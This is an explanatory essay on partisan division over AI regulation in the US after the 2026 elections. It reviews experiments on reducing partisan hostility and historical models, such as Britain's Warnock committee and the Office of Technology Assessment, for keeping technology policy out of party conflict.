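Both parties remain internally split on regulating AI models. In Newsweek's ratings, the average Republican and the average Democrat in Congress were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. But parties can have similar averages even when their members disagree widely, as with the delivery drones in the hypothetical country. The proposals of September 2026 suggest that this is also true of AI regulation, since Thune's position was closer to Klobuchar's than to Trump's.

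Data centres divide Congress far more clearly by party. Republicans averaged 3.64 on the scale and Democrats 1.97, even though most Republican voters oppose having a data centre nearby. Trump is probably the main reason. He has made data centres part of his economic record, and in August he wrote that communities should refuse them only if they want to end up "backwards and poor". Republicans in Congress had to choose between their president and many of their own voters, which gave Democrats a good reason to keep raising the subject.

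State politicians have been freer to follow their voters. Of 34 winning candidates for governor from both parties, 32 supported stronger regulation of data centres and 12 supported bans or moratoriums. In Wisconsin, the Democrat David Crowley first opposed a moratorium, then accepted one under pressure from his Republican opponent. When candidates accuse each other of being too soft on an industry, the dispute is intense but does not divide the parties the way climate change does.

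As of December 2026, AI has become partisan on questions where Trump has taken a firm and visible position, and much less so on others. The new Congress could speed up this division. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, after a campaign in which many of them attacked the industry, but Trump can veto their bills until 2029. Repeated vetoes would show Republican legislators clearly where he stands and make each bill a test of loyalty to him.

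Democrats also have a practical reason to prevent this. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House. Even with 258 seats, Democrats would need at least 32 House Republicans, as well as Republican votes in the Senate. The first revealing test will be whether Republicans such as Hawley and Thune still support AI rules when Democrats write the bill.

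## What has been shown to reduce hostility between political camps?

A Republican who helps Democrats pass an AI law may have to face voters who dislike Democrats. Researchers have tried to reduce this dislike with short videos, conversations between strangers, rearranged social media feeds and weekends of discussion. Most of these methods reduce it at first, but methods whose effects last, or that reach people who didn't sign up, are much harder to find.

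### Twenty-five short treatments

In the Strengthening Democracy Challenge, 419 academics and campaigners from 17 countries proposed 252 ways to make Americans less hostile to the other party or more attached to democratic rules. The organisers chose 25 and tested them in one online experiment with 32,059 Democrats and Republicans. Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*.

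Each person received one treatment or none and then answered questions that the researchers scored from 0 to 100. The measure of dislike combined a feeling thermometer with a choice of how much of 50 cents, in real money, to share with a stranger from the other party. People who received no treatment gave away 17.6 cents on average, and the treatments raised this by 2.2 cents. The sums are tiny, but using real money partly addresses Fiorina's objection that people lose nothing by giving a cold thermometer rating.

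Of the 25 treatments, 23 reduced dislike. The average reduction was 5.0 points, from a starting level of 68, and four treatments did much better than that:

- A video of British people who disagree about politics but get on well reduced dislike by 10.5 points. It began as a brewery's advert. According to *Political polarization threatens fairness and reciprocity in the USA*, pairs of strangers build a bar together, learn that they hold opposing views on subjects such as feminism or climate change, and choose to stay and talk over a beer.
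- A text arguing that the news media stir up division for profit, and that most people in both parties belong to an "exhausted majority", reduced it by 10.2 points.
- A text about the national identity that Democrats and Republicans share reduced it by 9.2 points.
- Short videos of Americans talking about what others may miss about them reduced it by 9.0 points.

Two treatments that showed people how much the parties agree on policy reduced hostility by only 3.3 and 3.4 points. Showing people likeable opponents evidently reduces hostility more than giving them statistics about common ground. Publicising that both parties want AI regulation might therefore be useful to legislators without making voters much friendlier to the other party.

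### Why liking opponents more is not enough

The organisers also asked whether people would accept their own party breaking democratic rules, for example by rejecting the result of an election it had lost. Only six treatments reduced support for such undemocratic practices, and only five reduced support for political violence. Four increased support for undemocratic practices, including the "exhausted majority" text, which had been among the best at reducing dislike.

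Before seeing the results, 98 academics and 51 practitioners forecast them. Both groups expected the treatments that most reduced dislike to also most improve democratic attitudes, with correlations of about 0.5 between the two effects. The actual correlation was 0.25 for undemocratic practices and −0.02 for violence, so a treatment's effect on dislike is almost no help in predicting whether it makes people less tolerant of violence.

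The treatment that most reduced support for undemocratic practices corrected a mistaken belief. People guessed how many supporters of the other party would back undemocratic actions, then saw survey results showing that few would. This reduced their own support by 5.8 points. One likely reason is that people excuse cheating by their own side when they expect the other side to cheat first. A Republican can come to like the Democrats in a video and still believe that Democrats would steal an election.

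Corrections did not always help, though. Another treatment told people that the average opponent would not welcome disasters, such as many Covid-19 deaths, as a way of winning the next election. It made people more willing to accept undemocratic practices. A correction apparently has to address the belief behind the attitude it is meant to change.

Appeals to fear were also unreliable. A video showed unrest and repression in countries where democracy had broken down, and ended with the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. It reduced support for undemocratic practices by 4.7 points but increased support for violence by 2.3. The increase came from the most conservative Republicans, and Voelkel and colleagues suggest that the Capitol footage caused it, since many Republicans regard the events there as a legitimate protest. A gentler advertisement from 2020 showed both candidates for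 governor of Utah promising to respect the election result. It reduced support for undemocratic practices and for violence by about 2 points each.

Treatments that reduced dislike of the other party did tend to make people less willing to vote for candidates of their own party who had broken democratic rules (the correlation between the two effects was 0.56). Voelkel and colleagues sensibly suggest that this is because abandoning a bad candidate helps the other party, which voters find easier to accept if they don't hate that party.

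### Talking to the other side

Real conversations can have larger effects than videos. In an American experiment, members of opposing parties talked with each other about their idea of a perfect day. *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization* reports that dislike fell by about as much as it had risen over the previous two decades. Attitudes to democratic accountability did not improve, even immediately after the conversations.

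British voters who discussed politics with a supporter of another party became more sympathetic to that party's supporters by 1.19 points on an 11-point scale, or about 12 points out of 100, according to *Cross-partisan discussions reduced political polarization between UK voters*. The effect was smaller when the two people disagreed.

Deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised in the late 1980s, is meant to make disagreement productive. Organisers survey a random sample of the public and invite its members to an event. Participants read briefing material that people on different sides have checked for balance, discuss it in small groups with trained moderators, and question experts who disagree with one another. They are not asked to reach a consensus, and at the end they answer the original survey again.

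In September 2019 an event called America in One Room brought 523 registered voters to Texas for a long weekend on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. A control group answered the same surveys without attending. Fishkin and colleagues reported in 2021 that Democrats and Republicans each warmed to the other party by more than 10 points on the feeling thermometer. They also moved closer on policy. For example, Republican support for making undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the country legally fell from about 80% to about 40%.

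These are among the largest changes anyone has reported, but it is unclear what caused them. The weekend combined reading, moderators, experts and meals with strangers, and the control group had none of these. Random invitations also don't guarantee a typical group, because people who hate political discussion can decline. Organisers have since used the method on many other subjects, including AI.

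### Machines as mediators and as opponents

Moderators and hotels are expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to automate part of the work. The best-known attempt is Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", introduced in a 2024 study in *Science*. Each member of a small group in Britain wrote an opinion on a public policy question. A language model drafted several statements meant to express the group's common ground, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system picked the statement with the broadest predicted support, the members criticised it, and the system revised it.

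Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The human mediators were other participants, not professionals, so they were fairly easy to outperform. The study also focused on whether people agreed on the questions, and people can agree without thinking better of each other's parties.

Later experiments have given language models other roles. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot played a party supporter. The researchers wanted to know why some political conversations reduce hostility and others don't. This is hard to study in human conversations because members of the other party usually disagree with you and members of your own party usually agree. With a chatbot, researchers can choose any combination of party and opinion.

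In September 2025, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each chose an issue they cared about, explained their position, and exchanged a few messages with a chatbot. The chatbot was randomly assigned to speak for their own party or the other one, and to agree or disagree with them. The table shows how the results, on scales from 0 to 100, differed from those of people whose chatbot spoke for their own party and agreed with them.

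| Chatbot's role | Gap in warmth between own party and the other | Perceived distance between the parties on the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent who agrees | −5.3 | −9.6 |
| Ally who disagrees | −3.1 | −4.6 |

An opponent who disagreed also narrowed the gap in warmth, by 3.0 points, but this effect disappeared among people who had correctly identified the chatbot's position. The evidence therefore favours the researchers' theory that conversations help most when they break the expected link between party and opinion. However, the study compared these conversations with a pleasant chat with an ally, which may itself have made people more partisan. Among Republicans, only the agreeing opponent had a clear effect.

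The agreeing opponent mostly made people warmer towards the other party, while the disagreeing ally mostly made them cooler towards their own. Both effects count as less affective polarisation because they narrow the gap between people's warmth towards the two parties, but only the first reduces hostility in the ordinary sense.

### Rearranging social media feeds

During the 2020 election, researchers working with Meta changed people's Facebook and Instagram feeds. They showed posts in chronological order, removed reshared posts, or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources. None of these changes affected how people felt about the other party.

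Later experiments targeted hostile posts directly. In the summer of 2024, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues asked users of X (formerly Twitter) to install a browser extension that rearranged their feeds for a week (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024). A language model identified political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as dislike of the other party or opposition to cooperating with it. These posts made up about a tenth of what people normally saw.

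In one experiment, 727 people either had these posts moved far down their feeds or kept their usual feeds. Moving the posts down made people 2.1 points warmer towards the other party. In a parallel experiment with 529 people, adding more such posts made people 2.5 points colder. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first effect could plausibly be as small as 0.15 points, so the two results together are better evidence than either alone. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of the site, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

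In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and longer test. They used five algorithms to change the feeds of Facebook, Reddit and X users for up to six months around the 2024 election. Some gave more prominence to posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and one added news from 95 credible sources with varied politics. The analysis covered 9,386 people, including a control group.

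On average, the algorithms narrowed the gap in warmth between people's own party and the other by 1.5 points. As with the disagreeing ally, part of this came from people feeling less warm towards their own side. Two of the five algorithms individually had a significant effect on polarisation, one that added news and one that promoted constructive posts while demoting insults and outrage. The algorithms did not detectably change support for political violence or empathy for the other side, and people reported slightly worse experiences online.

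With the changed feeds, people spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X, so a platform could make such changes without losing much of its users' attention. The experiment may understate the effect of a platform doing this itself, because the extension could not change feeds on phones, and politicians and journalists had no reason to write differently for a few thousand users.

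### How long do the effects last?

Researchers often express a treatment's effect as the number of years of rising hostility it reversed. By this measure, the average treatment in the Strengthening Democracy Challenge reversed about eight years of change. But the comparison makes a treatment whose effect fades within weeks look more effective than it is, because the hostility built up over decades and has lasted.

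| Treatment | First effect on dislike or the warmth gap | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| 25 short treatments (Voelkel and colleagues) | 5.0 points on average | Ten followed up after two weeks; about a third of the effect remained |
| Talk about a perfect day | Two decades' worth of increase | Gone within three months |
| Chatbot opponent who agrees (Kim and colleagues) | 5.3 points | No significant difference after at least four weeks |
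| Rearranged feeds (Stray and colleagues) | 1.5 points | Measured while the feeds were still altered |

The broadest review, *Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025), is equally discouraging. It combined 77 treatments from 25 published studies and found an average effect of 5.4 points on a 101-point scale. About three-quarters of that effect disappeared within a week and nearly all within two weeks, according to Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025). For comparison, hostility between the parties rose by 7% between the 2016 and 2020 elections.

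Holliday and colleagues found that neither combining treatments nor repeating them produced substantially larger or longer-lasting effects. They gave several treatments at once in an experiment with 3,500 people, and repeated a treatment over time in another with more than 5,000.

Hall, Solomon and colleagues (2025) reported more hopeful results in *Durably reducing partisan animosity through multiple scalable treatments*. They gave people three short treatments over a week, which showed members of the two parties getting on well, learning what the other side really thinks, and discovering similarities. At least a month later, participants still disliked the other party less. They also showed less dislike for a particular member of that party whom they had named beforehand, which makes the result harder to dismiss as a change in feelings about an abstract group.

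The two findings can both be true. If a treatment's initial effect is 10 points and two-thirds of it fades, a large survey can still detect the remaining 3 points. Choosing good treatments probably matters too, since the review averages over many weak ones. Even so, the evidence gives little reason to think a few videos could offset years of hostile campaigning.

Most of the people in these studies had also volunteered through survey panels, and researchers paid them for their attention. Outside an experiment, someone who dislikes Democrats can skip a video about friendly Democrats. Even in the chatbot experiment, people were most satisfied when they talked to an ally who agreed with them, and less satisfied with the conversations that reduced polarisation. In the feed experiment, only 3,739 of the 17,095 people who installed the extension answered the final survey.

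Changing a feed for everyone would avoid this problem, but only the platforms can do it. Holliday and colleagues conclude that lasting change will probably require altering how political leaders behave and their incentives to stoke conflict. Dartmouth reports that they still regard genuine dialogue as the most effective tool for individuals, though it is difficult to offer to millions of people.

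### Changing minds about policy or about people

People's feelings about their opponents can change without their opinions about policy changing. In the chatbot experiment, people thought better of the other party and believed it was closer to their own position, but their opinions on the issue stayed the same. This should reassure anyone who worries that such treatments are disguised persuasion. It also means that someone who opposed a rule on AI would probably still oppose it after the treatment.

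In a 2023 experiment on X, switching on the algorithmic feed changed some users' political views but not their dislike of the other party. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, assigned 4,965 users to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks. Among people who had previously avoided the algorithm, switching it on increased the priority they gave to issues such as immigration and crime by 4.7 percentage points and made them 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, perhaps because people kept following the conservative activists they had found through it.

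A treatment that only reduces dislike of the other party might still help legislation indirectly. In the Strengthening Democracy Challenge, the treatments that reduced dislike most also tended to increase people's support for cooperation between the parties (a correlation of 0.60) and their fairness in judging politically awkward facts (0.45). A legislator who works with the other side might then have less to fear from her own voters, even if they haven't changed their minds about her bill.

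Deliberative polls are unusual in having changed both policy opinions and feelings toward the other camp. They are also among the few treatments that give people time to study what a proposal would do. This is consistent with experiments in which Americans relied less on their party once they had factual details of a policy, although a weekend of discussion gives people much more than facts.

It is unclear whether warmer feelings toward the other party make people less likely to judge a policy by its party label. A direct test would repeat Cohen's experiment, which put party labels on welfare plans, after showing half the students the brewery's video. If the students who saw the video followed the labels as closely as the others, tribal dynamics would have persisted even though the two sides felt better about each other.

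## Could AI policy be made in ways that keep it out of party conflict?

Most treatments that make voters friendlier to the other party wear off within weeks. Another approach is to make policy in ways that give politicians less reason to fight over it, without trying to change how voters feel. Governments and campaigners have tried this with embryo research, nuclear power and other technologies, and some people now want to use the same methods for AI.

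### Allies in both parties and a single cause

If a law has prominent supporters in both parties, neither party's voters get a clear signal from their leaders to oppose it. Heninger thinks environmentalists neglected Republicans, and his most important recommendation in AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* is to build alliances in both parties. He advises campaigners to get to know congressional staff and think-tank analysts on both sides, and to keep trying after one party starts to turn against them. He also suggests that Al Gore might have made his 2006 film *An Inconvenient Truth* less divisive by working with a Republican who supported climate policy, such as John McCain.

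Heninger also warns against mission creep, in which a movement gradually adopts its allies' other goals. Suppose 70% of voters want strict AI rules, and a group campaigning for them also takes positions on abortion and the Middle East, each shared by half of voters. If opinions on the three subjects were unrelated, only 17.5% of voters (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5) would agree with the group on everything. Most people will support a group they partly disagree with, so the real loss would be smaller. But because Americans' opinions line up with their party, the supporters it lost would come mainly from one party.

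*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* argues that AI safety organisations should take no position on other subjects, that their best-known people should keep other causes to themselves, and that the movement should deliberately recruit champions on the left and the right. This doesn't mean avoiding politics, since treaties and limits on computing power are political. The article gives the example of an astronomer who discovers an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth, warns Congress about it, and keeps tweeting about zoning. People would reasonably wonder whether she believed in the asteroid.

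The alliance that stopped Congress from blocking state AI laws in 2025 shows that such cooperation is possible. A reader of Transformer, a publication about AI, gives another example, in which Trump supporters helped resist Senator Mike Lee's plan to sell public land. But both alliances only had to block a proposal.

One reader of the asteroid essay thought that keeping away from the left had already done harm, because people worried about AI lacked the left's suspicion of the profit motive, joined the companies building AI, and so helped start the race they feared. The author replied that much of the left either thinks AI doesn't work or focuses on everyday harms, and that some Republicans, such as Josh Hawley and Ron DeSantis, are worried too. Neither could show what would have happened if those people had not kept away from the left.

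Staying silent on other subjects also can't help campaigners much if their main demand already sounds partisan. The author admits that "regulate tech companies" sounds left-wing and "beat China" sounds right-wing. A company that would lose money from a rule can tell Republicans that the rule is a left-wing project, however careful the campaigners have been.

Heninger's advice to work on local issues, where national leaders give fewer cues, fits the votes on data centres in 2026. But it conflicts with his advice to stay narrow. A group that worries about extinction and campaigns about electricity bills has taken on a second cause, and its new allies may not care about the first. Heninger responds that the movement should not let any local partnership define it. He also warns against learning too much from the history of one movement.

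### A committee of experts: Britain's success

Politicians can also hand a dispute to people who don't need votes. Britain did this after the first "test-tube baby", Louise Brown, was born in 1978. The public first welcomed in-vitro fertilisation (IVF) but became more critical, partly because nobody had decided what to do with spare embryos. In 1982 the government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* (Cavaliere, 2017) describes how some people wanted to ban embryo research because they believed that life begins at fertilisation, while others wanted to allow it for as long as scientists could keep an embryo alive.

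The committee took evidence from about 300 experts and organisations and received 695 submissions from the public. According to *The beginning of becoming a human*, the committee declined to say when a person's life begins, because the answer mixes facts with moral judgements. Instead, it asked up to what stage of development it could be justifiable to destroy an embryo. Members considered limits of 5 and 11 days after fertilisation. They settled on 14 days because Anne McLaren, a biologist on the committee, pointed out that the first trace of the brain and spinal cord appears at about that time. That is also the last point at which an embryo can split into twins.

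Parliament put the limit into law in 1990 and created a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, to license clinics and research. The main parties let their members vote as they wished. Nearly every country that explicitly permits embryo research now has a version of the limit, according to *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule*.

The committee produced a rule that people could accept while they continued to disagree about embryos. Three of its members refused to endorse the recommendations on research, and some Conservatives and Christian scientists campaigned against them. People on both sides called the limit arbitrary, since an embryo hardly changes between day 13 and day 15. The committee never published its evidence, so outsiders can't check how it weighed the submissions.

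In January 2026 Baroness Harding, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, asked the government to consider something similar for AI as capable as people. Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026) records her argument that nobody is deciding how AI models should behave, although Britain's AI Security Institute studies their behaviour.

An AI committee would have a harder job than Warnock's. In the 1980s scientists could keep embryos alive for only about a week, so a 14-day limit didn't stop any experiment they could do. The limit began to matter in 2016, when two teams kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days, and scientists soon called for an extension. A limit on the most advanced AI would cost companies money immediately. Britain also took eight years to get from Warnock's appointment to a law, and AI changes a great deal in that time.

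The American case is a stronger reason for doubt. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* notes that a US government advisory board proposed the same 14-day limit in 1979, five years before Warnock's report and also after extensive public consultation. Congress never made it law, and embryo research became part of the conflict over abortion. Since the same compromise failed in the US, its quality can't fully explain why it succeeded in Britain.

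### A standing expert office: America's failure

In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), partly so it wouldn't have to rely on the president's experts. Members of both parties and both chambers sat on its board. The office produced about 750 reports and other documents over more than two decades, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, and it usually set out options without recommending one.

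This caution did not protect the office from accusations of bias. In 1984 it published a critical study of Ronald Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised the office's independence and quality controls but accused it of trying to discredit the shield at the expense of balanced analysis. Three outside analysts who reviewed the study commended it, but Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence. Rush Holt, a physicist who later served in Congress as a Democrat, said the office had concluded that the technology wouldn't work as claimed and had said so. If he was right, an honest assessment looked partisan because a president had already committed to the opposite view. An AI office would face the same problem whenever it contradicted a president.

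After Republicans took control of Congress in 1995, they stopped funding the office as part of a campaign to shrink government. They argued mainly that other agencies did the same work. Critics also complained that reports could take 18 months or more and arrive after Congress had decided. Two Republicans, Amo Houghton and Henry Hyde, broke with their party and supported keeping a smaller version, with 140 of its 190 jobs and $15 million of its $22 million budget, but they lost.

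The two countries' experts had different kinds of protection. Warnock's committee did one job and disbanded, and the regulator that followed had legal powers that only Parliament could remove. The OTA needed new funding every year from the politicians whose ideas it examined. Legal powers don't protect experts completely, because a government can still replace the experts, as the US government did with its vaccine advisers in 2025.

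### Opponents who write down what they share

Two influential accounts of AI's future appeared in April 2025. "AI 2027" describes a near future in which AI automates AI research and soon far surpasses people. "AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will spread gradually, like electricity or the internet. That July, people from both sides spent two days at a workshop looking for things they strongly disagreed about in the near term, and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a participant, drafted a joint statement, and the others rewrote it until it represented their views. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published it in Asterisk as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

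They agreed on 11 points. On policy, they want independent auditors to evaluate the most advanced systems, developers to disclose their safety measures, and governments to strengthen protection for whistleblowers and hire people who understand the technology. They think current AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons, and that it would be dangerous for a company to make rapid advances in secret. They also agree that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good.

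They still disagree about the future. Three of them gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for AI that can do virtually everything as well as the best people. The other two expect people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. But both sides think audits are worthwhile, so a legislator can require one without deciding who is right. California, New York and Illinois have already passed laws that include some of these measures.

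Shared beliefs can still be wrong. The group expected that AI would be unable to discover new science independently by early 2029, but by late 2026 AI had proved major open conjectures in mathematics. The case for audits doesn't depend on that forecast.

Agreement is much harder when people have to agree on how large the risk is. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks in 2023 discussing whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

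| | Worried group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Median time spent on the project | 31 hours | 80 hours |
| Median probability at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Median probability at the end | 20% | 0.12% |

Many participants said other people's arguments were not why they had changed their forecasts. They could summarise one another's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. The researchers also looked for events before 2030 that would narrow the gap, but they expected one of the best candidates to close only about 1.2 of the 22.7 points, or 5%. The groups were much closer on whether AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years, which the worried group put at 40% and the sceptics at 30%.

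This result is fairly typical of cooperation between opponents. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on researchers who had worked with their critics. When asked whether anyone had changed their mind, about 34% described a change, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated.

People who disagree about a policy can also agree on how to settle a narrower question. In September 2024 the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which supports regulation, worked with an economist who opposed SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI. They polled 1,018 likely voters, and supporters of the bill outnumbered opponents 2.5 to 1, according to AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* (2024). The economist's involvement makes it harder to dismiss the result as slanted. But Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill later that month.

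The signers of the 2025 statement were researchers who wanted to find agreement, and did not include the investors and populists who influence the parties most. Bristow and colleagues recommend encouraging "surprising validators", people who say publicly when they agree with the other side, so that others who privately agree feel less alone.

The person who speaks up can suffer for it. The New Atlantis' *Democracy and the Nuclear Stalemate* describes Juanita Ellis, a church secretary who fought the licensing of the Comanche Peak nuclear plant in Texas. With the help of engineers who had worked there, her group showed that the plant's pipe supports were faulty, and inspectors eventually found more than 5,000 defective ones. A new manager offered her a seat on the plant's safety board, and she dropped her opposition. The anti-nuclear movement then treated her as an outcast. The plant has had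 a clean safety record since it opened in 1990.

### Asking the public to deliberate

A citizens' assembly or deliberative poll gives a decision to people with no donors or primary voters to please. In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on the proposals in Colorado's AI Act, which covers programs that help decide, for example, who gets a job or a home. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67.

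Groups of this size can reveal large changes of opinion but are too small to measure party differences well. If the national participants included 80 Democrats and 80 Republicans, the margin of error on the gap between them would be about 15 points, so the poll couldn't reliably distinguish a 10-point gap from none.

The University of Maryland's surveys are much larger. They build on earlier surveys that briefed people before asking their opinion. The table shows support in the Program for Public Consultation's February 2026 national survey of 2,509 adults.

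| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a federal agency to monitor and regulate AI | 85% | 79% | 6 points |
| Test new AI programs before they make critical decisions | 82% | 78% | 4 points |
| Let the government audit such programs already in use | 77% | 73% | 4 points |
| Negotiate a treaty to regulate large-scale AI | 82% | 78% | 4 points |
| Require labels on AI-generated images, video and audio | 88% | 89% | 1 point |

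The researchers chose policies that already had support in both parties, so these small gaps aren't evidence that deliberation produces agreement. They do suggest that an assembly would add little by debating whether to regulate AI at all. It would be more useful on difficult choices, such as how much economic growth to give up for safety, or who should pay when an AI system causes harm.

Involving people early may also prevent opposition. In 2011 the biotechnology company Oxitec discussed its genetically modified mosquitoes with communities in the Brazilian state of Bahia before testing them there, and people who had been doubtful became enthusiastic. In Key West, Florida, the company sought federal approval before consulting residents, and more than 100,000 people signed a petition against it. The New Atlantis attributes the opposition to the lack of consultation. But Key West has only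 about 25,000 people, so most of the signers must have lived elsewhere, and meetings with residents would not have reached them.

AI policy has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Two hundred people can study a subject for a weekend, but other voters will still hear about it from politicians and advertisements. Nobody has to follow an assembly's advice either. Companies including Microsoft and DoorDash have joined a forum on AI agents organised by the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, but they can ignore what participants say.

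### Keeping a law quiet

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argue that most policy is made by small groups of officials, legislators and lobbyists who treat it as a technical matter and change it gradually. Occasionally a crisis or a campaign turns a subject into a national dispute, and policy then changes suddenly. As long as a subject stays technical, party leaders have little reason to take sides.

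Gun control shows how quickly an issue can become partisan. Officials once treated it mainly as a way to prevent crime. At a convention in 1977, members of the National Rifle Association shifted the group's focus from hunting and marksmanship to defending the right to own guns. Gun control later became one of the most partisan issues in American politics, with some states loosening their laws and others tightening them. Some measures still have wide support in both parties, such as keeping guns from people under restraining orders for domestic violence.

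The 2026 campaigns drew public attention to AI, but few voters have opinions about how AI companies should report accidents. One proposal is a confidential database where the companies would report accidents and near misses, like the system American pilots use. It would give politicians of both parties the same facts, and it would be hard to turn into an attack advertisement.

Laws that get little public attention have weaknesses. If few voters know about a rule, few will defend it when a company asks for an exemption, and lobbyists have more influence when nobody else is watching. A serious AI accident would also immediately bring AI policy to national attention. Legislators could keep using a reporting system that already existed, but if there were none, they would probably have to create one during a party fight.

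### The case for letting the parties fight

Some people think trying to keep AI out of party politics is a mistake. Parties can mobilise volunteers, donors and voters for years, which a committee of experts cannot do. The reader who wanted safety campaigners to join the left made a version of this argument, believing that more people on the left would then fear that AI could kill everyone. With the 2022 climate law, one party achieved a lot alone, but its opponents later undid much of it.

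A second argument is that expert bodies hide political choices. The New Atlantis gives estimates of deaths from the Chernobyl nuclear accident that range from fewer than 200 to 985,000. The lowest includes only deaths that can be directly attributed to radiation. The highest assumes that the accident caused every death among the clean-up workers and extends their death rate to distant communities. A figure of 4,000 from several United Nations agencies covers only the most contaminated areas, so it also depends on a choice about which deaths to count, even though it looks like a sensible compromise. More data would not remove the need to make that choice.

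The physicist Alvin Weinberg called such questions "trans-scientific", because people can state them as questions of fact but science can't answer them. The chance of an AI catastrophe may be another. An expert agency run by the worried group in Rosenberg and colleagues' study would probably regulate very differently from one run by the sceptics, and both could say they were following the evidence.

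The New Atlantis also argues that American nuclear power suffered from too little public argument in its early years. The US Navy chose a type of reactor that suited submarines, and power companies built much larger versions before anyone had properly compared the alternatives. These reactors need constant cooling, even when switched off, to prevent a meltdown. The essay recommends developing risky technologies slowly and in several forms, with citizens involved throughout, so that people discover mistakes while they can still correct them. That is sensible if early mistakes are small. But people who expect AI to escape human control think that the first serious mistake could be irreversible, so they would want limits in place before anyone takes that risk.

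Even-handedness can also favour whoever benefits from the current rules. If every AI law needs support from both parties, either party can block it, and companies can continue as before. This objection is strongest in Congress, which still has not passed a law governing the most advanced models, and weaker in states where one party can legislate alone. A campaign group that criticises both parties whenever it criticises one may also mislead voters when one party's policy is clearly worse.

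### What could work after the 2026 elections

Democrats can't pass a federal AI law alone before 2029 because Trump can veto it. Campaigners who want a law sooner need Republican allies, preferably as sponsors from the start, because Republican voters are more likely to oppose a bill they already associate with Democrats.

In 2026 members of both parties in Congress passed a housing law that offered tax incentives for affordable homes and barred corporations from owning more than 350 single-family houses. The law did not increase spending on rental assistance, although majorities of both parties' supporters favored doing so in the University of Maryland's surveys. An AI law might also win votes from both parties if it left out measures that voters support but politicians find harder to accept.

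The measures in the 2025 joint statement are good candidates for a first bill, because people with opposite expectations of AI support them and some states already require similar things. A ban on superintelligence would be much riskier. Heninger thinks a lost vote on flawed legislation helped opponents of climate policy organise, and he advises campaigners not to repeat the mistake. Supporters of a ban could reply that a bold proposal makes an audit law look moderate, and that a weak law might not prevent a catastrophe. Heninger's evidence can't settle this, because the energy tax was badly designed as well as ambitious.

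A new federal AI agency is popular in surveys but looks less promising for now, because Trump would choose its leaders and most Democrats have little confidence in the government to regulate AI. Congress could instead expand the technology staff of its auditing agency, the Government Accountability Office, which produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. Congress could also reopen the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) without a new founding law, because it never repealed the old one. In 2019 the House approved $6 million to reopen the office, but the final budget did not include the money.

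Deliberation is more likely to work at the state level than nationally. A state could convene a citizens' panel before a vote on data centres and send the panel's findings to every household. That would reach far more voters than a national weekend event. This approach would work best where party leaders haven't yet taken sides.
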